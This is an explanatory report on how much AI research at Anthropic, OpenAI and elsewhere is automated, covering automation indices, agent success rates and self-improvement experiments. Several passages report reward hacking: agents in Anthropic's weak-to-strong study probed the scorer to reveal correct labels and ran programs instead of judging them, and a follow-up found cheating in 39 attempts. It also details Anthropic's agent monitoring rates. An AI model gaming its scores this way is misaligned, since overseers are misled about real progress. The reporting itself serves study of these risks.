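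Spending on human work has grown even as models have taken over more of the writing and grading. One explanation is that models do the routine work cheaply, leaving people with the tasks that models still get wrong, and those tasks keep changing. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, said he wrote problems that he was sure no model would solve for two years, then watched ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

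## How much of the research at AI companies AI carries out

Once a company has its training data, it still has to decide what kind of model to build, run experiments and interpret the results. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of this research and development. In November OpenAI announced that its agents finish 46% of research tasks of a certain length by themselves. The two percentages measure different things, and an agent could score well on both without contributing any original ideas.

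### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The 26% comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic plans to update regularly. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 records, which included internal documents and Slack messages. It sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category. A separate Claude model then rated how automated the work was on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human).

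According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work in August was at AL4, where AI does most of a task under a person's supervision. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so around two-thirds was at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions.

Epoch labels AL4 "leads," but at that level the person who makes the request directs the work. Some news coverage overstated the 26% figure, such as Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, which describes Claude as "directing" more than a quarter of the company's research.

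The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, according to both Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It rose so steeply partly because a task adds nothing to the AL4 share until it crosses the line from AL3. If an agent needed six corrections on a task in February and two in August, a judge might well move the task up a level, though a person still has to watch over it. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of them at once.

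The share of tasks that AI leads can also rise because the mix of work changes. If AI leads 10 of a team's 100 tasks, and the team then takes on 20 more of the same kind, AI leads 30 of 120. Its share rises from 10% to 25%, although no task has become more automated. Something like this probably happened at Anthropic, where Claude has done repairs that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

Claude rates its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The ratings could overstate or understate Claude's share. A researcher who decides over lunch to drop an approach may leave no record of it, while an agent that carries out the decision leaves a long one, which would make the human part look smaller than it was. People may also use Claude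 for a task without mentioning it on Slack. Asking the people who did the work to rate a random sample of it would give some idea of how large the error is.

AL4 also requires a person to supervise, which is hard to imagine with about 30,000 agents running at once. Anthropic has an automated monitor check every action before an agent takes it, and in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, so people see between one in a million and one in two million transcripts this way. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour. The engineer who requested the work is supposed to check it separately, and the monitoring figures don't show how carefully engineers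 do this.

### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached this goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

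Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. The definition is also easy to meet because it sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI reported that its agents still needed a lot of steering, which fits the term "intern". Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

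OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, a second report with the same main title, estimates how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they overlap.

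| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. It has to be fast and work with a lot of other software, which may be why agents so often fail when they work on it. An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when a known measurement goes wrong.

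Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose researchers gave agents only two jobs, monitoring runs and writing inference code, and agents kept succeeding at the rates in the table, 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code. If monitoring went from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to about 47% without the agents getting any better.

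The real mix of work did shift in that direction for part of the year. In OpenAI's September report, which sorts the agents' output by type of work, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, had grown notably. But researchers were also giving the agents longer and more ambitious tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Grouping the tasks by length deals with only part of this, because two three-hour tasks can be very different. The change in mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise at both lengths, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it explains.

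The 46% is a share of the tasks that people chose to give to an agent, not of all the research. A researcher who expects an agent to fail at a task may not assign it. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Anthropic reports a much higher result on a similar measure. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced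 the crash and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days.

That doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than OpenAI's agents. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, and OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would need to do them. The companies also give their agents different work and use different judges.

### How much researchers use agents

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices that outside customers would pay.

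| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI also measures how long the agents run, counting eight hours as one workday. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae reports that by October it used 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. The October figure is not directly comparable with the August one because it also counts weekends. For someone who works five days a week, it equals about 8 agent-workdays per working day.

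An agent that spends the night on a dead end adds as much running time as one that solves the problem, so these figures don't show that OpenAI has the equivalent of eight extra researchers for each one it employs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly treats the August figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's research staff seem to find the agents very useful. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but there is also some evidence from behaviour. Several OpenAI teams used to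 hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

### Who had the ideas

A laboratory could have AI do all its coding and monitoring and still depend on people to come up with ideas. OpenAI's November report therefore also covers what the researchers who worked on its two latest models said about where the main ideas behind them came from. Infobae gives the fullest account of their answers.

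| Model | Pretraining ideas | Post-training and safety-monitoring ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | All from people | All from people |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Some developed in conversation with Codex | All from people |

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, and said models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one pretraining researcher credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with identifying key insights while they worked together. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

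The second case is difficult to classify because the researcher had the idea first but might have abandoned it if Codex hadn't modified it. A count of human ideas and AI ideas would have to label it as one or the other, which is less informative than the researcher's description.

These accounts also rely on memory. Someone who talks to an agent all day may forget who suggested something first, and may think of the agent's suggestion as their own after improving it. They may also credit the agent with an idea that it found in their notes or learned from a paper that people wrote. Researchers have some reason to claim credit for themselves, and a company that sells Codex has some reason to credit Codex.

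Even when the idea came out of a conversation, a person decided it was worth pursuing. The Copyright Office gives Jason Allen no credit as an author for picking his favourite image, but picking matters more in AI research, where ideas are plentiful and computing power is limited. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

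The same report finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents produce. This fits the researchers' accounts, but the share of text may understate how much agents influence a project's direction. An agent can suggest dropping one experiment and running another in a single sentence, while the code for the new experiment may take thousands of lines.

GPT-6 Astra is also a poor guide to what agents can contribute now. OpenAI's researchers must have settled on many of its central ideas months before the September release, when they were working with weaker agents. The change between the two models is recent, and the evidence for it is a few people's accounts of one part of the work. Those accounts show that an agent can contribute to an idea that OpenAI's researchers consider important, but they are not enough to establish a trend.

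Pretraining may simply be the easiest place for this to happen. A small training run measures how accurately the model predicts text, so a researcher and an agent can try a suggestion and soon see whether it helped. It is often harder to tell whether a change in post-training has improved a model's answers.

OpenAI's researchers mostly think they are still better than the agents at judging what is worth doing. Some told the company that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which questions and approaches are promising, and produce slop that people must review closely before scaling it up. TechRadar adds that agents are weak at planning experiments and that their work can look finished but need a lot of correction. iXBT quotes a pretraining researcher who believed their own sense of which ideas deserved attention was better than the agents', but was not at all sure this would last.

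People still have most of the ideas, and how much that matters depends on how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that Claude does well. On this view, AI could do most of the work of improving AI without having a great idea.

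But OpenAI's researchers could name central ideas behind each of two models that the company released less than three months apart. Most of these ideas were presumably much smaller advances than the transformer, but the people who built the models still thought they mattered. Routine work needs judgement too, since somebody has to decide which failures are worth investigating and whether an improvement is real. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, in both engineering and research.

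### Choosing the next step in an experiment

Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this judgement. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found a moment in each when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It gave several Claude models only the part of the session before that moment and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude with access to the session's outcome then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

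Anthropic's best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The researcher had chosen badly in all 129 of the moments compared, so a model with worse judgement overall could still often make a better choice. The results therefore don't show that Claude has better research judgement than the people at Anthropic.

To check for bias in the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not always side with the AI.

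The two results can be combined to show how much the selection matters. If e is the share of moments in which researchers choose badly, the model's suggestion wins overall in a share of

0.64 × e + 0.20 × (1 − e)

If researchers go wrong a quarter of the time, the model wins 31% of the comparisons. It wins more than half only if they go wrong more than 68% of the time, which seems unlikely for skilled people working on their own experiments. The calculation is rough because the 20% is Anthropic's figure for its models in general and because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

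Hindsight affects both results. Some of the detours were probably sensible choices that turned out badly, and a judge that knows the outcome will mark the researcher down for them, so the 64% may overstate how well the models choose. In the second set, the model had to beat a step that the judge already knew had worked, so the 20% may understate it. A fairer test would use a random sample of decisions and a judge that hadn't seen the outcomes.

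Both models faced the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic treats the result as an early signal. It argues that everyday research is largely a series of such decisions, which is plausible, but a person had already chosen the problem in all these sessions.

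### How far to trust the figures

The success rates, the automation index and the next-step test all depend on an AI judge. If the judge is always a little too generous, the scores will be too high but the trend may still be right. It is a more serious problem if agents get better at producing work that looks finished, because the judge could then miss more mistakes each month and report false progress. The idea attributions avoid this problem because they come from people. Like the other measures, they suggest that AI has taken over much more of the work of carrying out research than of choosing what to do.

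Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Toner and colleagues say public information on the automation of AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases". It isn't clear whether reporting a high figure benefits the companies. It may impress investors, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, but it may also alarm people who worry about losing control of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both want more disclosure across the industry, and OpenAI says the law should require it.

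For a report published in November, Anthropic gave METR a closer look than most outsiders have had, letting it examine internal data and interview researchers about the pace of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that summarises part of the findings. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic removed a good deal of the report before publication, partly to avoid showing competitors how to develop AI faster, and McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

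## Research projects that AI agents ran from start to finish

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI come from workplaces where a researcher can step in at any time. In other experiments, an AI agent works alone on a research problem from the first idea to the final result, so they show more clearly what it can do without help. People still chose the problem in all of these experiments, and in most they also chose the measure used to score the agent's progress.

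### Programs that design neural networks

Researchers used to design a neural network's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers) by hand. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to design others that recognise objects in photographs. The controller chose each layer's settings one at a time, picking from four options each for the height, width and number of its filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across an image. Software then built the network, trained it on 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so choices that led to above-average accuracy became more likely in later designs.

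Each layer is defined by three choices with four options each, so there are 64 possible layers and about 69 billion possible six-layer networks. The controller tried 12,800 designs. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this took three to four weeks on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and later methods needed far less computation. Zoph and Le tuned the training settings of the best design themselves. Their best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier network of a similar kind.

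The controller could choose only from the types of layer that Zoph and Le had given it. The networks it designed recognised objects in images, such as frogs and trucks, and could not in turn design a better controller.

### Loops that propose, run and score

Newer systems use a language model in place of the controller, so they can rewrite a program instead of choosing from a menu. One of the best known is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A user gives it a problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

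1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best programs join the collection from which later prompts draw.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

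It also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. One calculation became 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so that calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Here AI did improve the process that makes it, but a 1% saving only makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train and doesn't make it noticeably better at proposing changes.

In an update a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. This is Google's own claim, but the method seems to work outside Google too. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

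Google usually took hours to set up a mathematical problem, but setup can take much longer when the goal is harder to state. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves whatever program the user gives it, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with one coding agent with two simple tools. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a feature that might help and adds it to its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins an archive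 if it can still edit code. Versions that score well and have few descendants are the most likely to produce the next version, but weak ones keep some chance because a poor version may lead to a good one.

Over 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when each new agent could build only on the latest version, so self-modification and the archive of earlier versions both helped.

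| System | What the program could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Layer settings and the links between layers | The menu of settings, the images, the accuracy score and the controller's design |
| AlphaEvolve | The code of the starting program | The problem, the starting program and the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and working methods | The language model, the coding tests and the rules for choosing parents |

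The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed the same, so all the gains came from using it better, such as through improved tools for editing files. Zhang and colleagues treat a higher coding score as a sign that the agent is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task too. This is plausible, but the benchmarks don't directly measure the agent's ability to modify itself.

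*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Companies run similar loops on their own tools. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its M2.7 model spent 100 rounds improving a piece of programming software without help, for a 30% gain. Outsiders can't check this gain because MiniMax measured it with in-house tests.

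### Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which are sometimes wrong. In this study, the weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

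The floor is the teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. The study's score is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 97% of the gap brings the student to 79.4%, and recovering 23% brings it to 64.6%.

In the study's main results, two researchers recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning four published methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents came up with their own methods, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. One method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, corrects the labels partly using the student's own judgement, and trains the student on them.

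People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing the weight of some examples. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and recovered nearly three times the human figure. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their results.

The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers were tuning old methods and the agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. The best score from many attempts is partly luck. Some agents also exploited the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the program instead. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers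 had predicted these tricks.

On new tasks, which are a better test of the methods, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the 97% method, which may never have been tested on the production system.

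### A follow-up on ten safety failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. They read the literature, proposed a method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt.

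The score was again the share of a gap that the agents closed, this time the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from them entirely. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

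For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults after up to eight hours of work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues read this as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

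Giving agents a researcher's idea as a starting point did not improve their results, partly because the published research they had read first already contained good human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on one technique that built on earlier published work.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating by AI agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

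The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's safety score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. The result may overstate how safe the model became, because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score, which covers only the ten faults. Still, Sonnet 5 did a useful part of the work on a stronger model.

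### Papers sent to peer review

Most research has no automatic score, so some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for reviewers to judge. AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where reviewers did not know who had written each. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language research. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

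*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts these cases and argues that acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, three submissions give a 27% chance of at least one acceptance, and twenty give an 88% chance. Sakana disclosed its two failures, but three papers are too few to show how reliable its system is.

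### Research questions without a score

To judge open-ended research another way, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its use of Claude, and time on GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

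They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

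The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The agents went wrong when an idea did not work. The agent on the personas question had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours on little evidence, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. One of the authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

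AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never restarted with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent. A human researcher with a failing project and money left would probably have tried another approach.

The sample was small, at two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some leading members of the team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose. Those views could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs, but a second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on different software produced many of the same failures. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, so newer systems may do better.

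### How far these loops are from self-improvement

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model by itself. Over four rounds and several weeks, it adjusted the data and methods and kept what worked. The gains were slight, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, which summarises a Live Science article. The system also ran on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but its developers had no human results to compare it with at those sizes. They claim only that theirs is the first publicly reported autonomous post-training run at the 30-billion scale.

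UA.News also describes a preprint, posted on 10 September 2026, that divides self-improving AI into five levels. At the lower levels, people control most of the development. At higher levels, the system finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and at the top level it also improves its method of self-improvement. According to the preprint, such systems need a lot of computing power and human oversight, and a model can raise its test scores by exploiting flaws in the tests.

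Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training show a path to full self-improvement. He notes that systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that it is much harder to build AI that conducts research on its own, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) similarly distinguishes improving components under human direction from a process that sustains itself.

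Bentley is right that the loop is old. Zoph and Le's controller learned from feedback in 2016, and AlphaEvolve uses a form of evolutionary search. The part that makes the proposals has changed. A language model can read a failed run's logs, find the cause and write a fix, whereas the controller learned only that a design had scored badly. This lets one kind of system work on many more problems, but it doesn't answer the objection about who runs the rest of the process. Other people had pretrained the model that A-Evolve-Training began with and designed the chips it used.

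People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement exists partly because they define it differently. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers now use the term for loops that improve an agent's prompts, tools or memory while the model itself stays fixed. Such loops already exist, but full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, does not.

### Who chooses the score

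The agents' best results came on problems where software could score each attempt. For example, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these numbers can't be used to predict how much Claude could speed up real training.

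People made some of the research decisions in the April study before the agents began. They chose to study weak-to-strong supervision, and they chose how to measure it and which data to use. Anthropic picked that problem because it has a single objective measure, and says most safety problems are not so neat. People also had to notice when agents raised the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

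Nobody knows how much AI research can be turned into problems of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say it is unclear how far progress at the leading companies depends on answering open-ended questions rather than raising well-defined scores.

AI might also learn to score open-ended research reliably, which could give other agents a target to work towards. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewing agent never accepted a draft, and the human experts agreed with its verdict. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

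## Whether AI labour is speeding up AI development

A company can hand most of its research work to AI and still develop models only a little faster, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, made a similar argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer, which speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The formula that bears his name, Amdahl's law, works for any job. If f is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

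1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days' worth of the work tenfold. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days.

If Claude instantly did the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that it "leads", and nothing else changed, 100 days of work would shrink to 74, a speed-up of about 1.35. But AI also helps with the work that people still direct, which is around two-thirds of the total. If that work also went 1.5 times as fast, the 100 days would shrink to about 52, a speed-up of 1.9. These figures are only illustrations, because Anthropic's index counts tasks rather than the hours required for the formula.

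Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same work as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. A team like this may not finish any sooner, but it may learn more. But some of the time in AI development is not spent on labour. Experiments have to wait for chips, and a long training run takes just as long even if an agent wrote its code in a minute.

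### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents. Assuming that each line is as useful as a line from before 2025, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done overall.

A simple example shows why such a large increase in code is hard to reconcile with a small gain. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, and each result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding took none of her time, she could produce twice as many results, using twice as much code. On the same assumptions, eight times as much code would mean that coding had taken up seven-eighths of her job, which seems too high for someone who also has to read, plan and interpret results.

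A looser model lets extra code make up for some of the other work:

research output = Cᵃ × W¹⁻ᵃ

Here C is the amount of code, W is the amount of other work and a is the share of the job that used to be coding. If W stays the same, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output when a is 1/2, and twice when a is 1/3.

The weak point is the assumption that the extra code is as useful as the old, since nobody would have bothered to write some of it by hand. A reader replying to Kwa online argued that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that the team may find good ones only about as often as before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but nobody else did.

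### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

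Much of this evidence comes from informal Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions that their colleagues could see. Enthusiasts may also be more likely to vote. The question is hard to answer too, because someone who has used agents every day for months has to imagine doing the same work without them. METR (2026) considers surveys useful but warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The developers in its 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

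Anthropic's February risk report relied on a staff survey. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

A claim about productivity can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

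Even if the figure of 12 were right, it would not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if staff did 55% of the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and the other 45% took as long as before, the whole process would be only about twice as fast. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is also twofold, but it compares the company with its own past rather than with a company that has no AI.

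### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, training methods, staffing and the use of agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

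METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In other words, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

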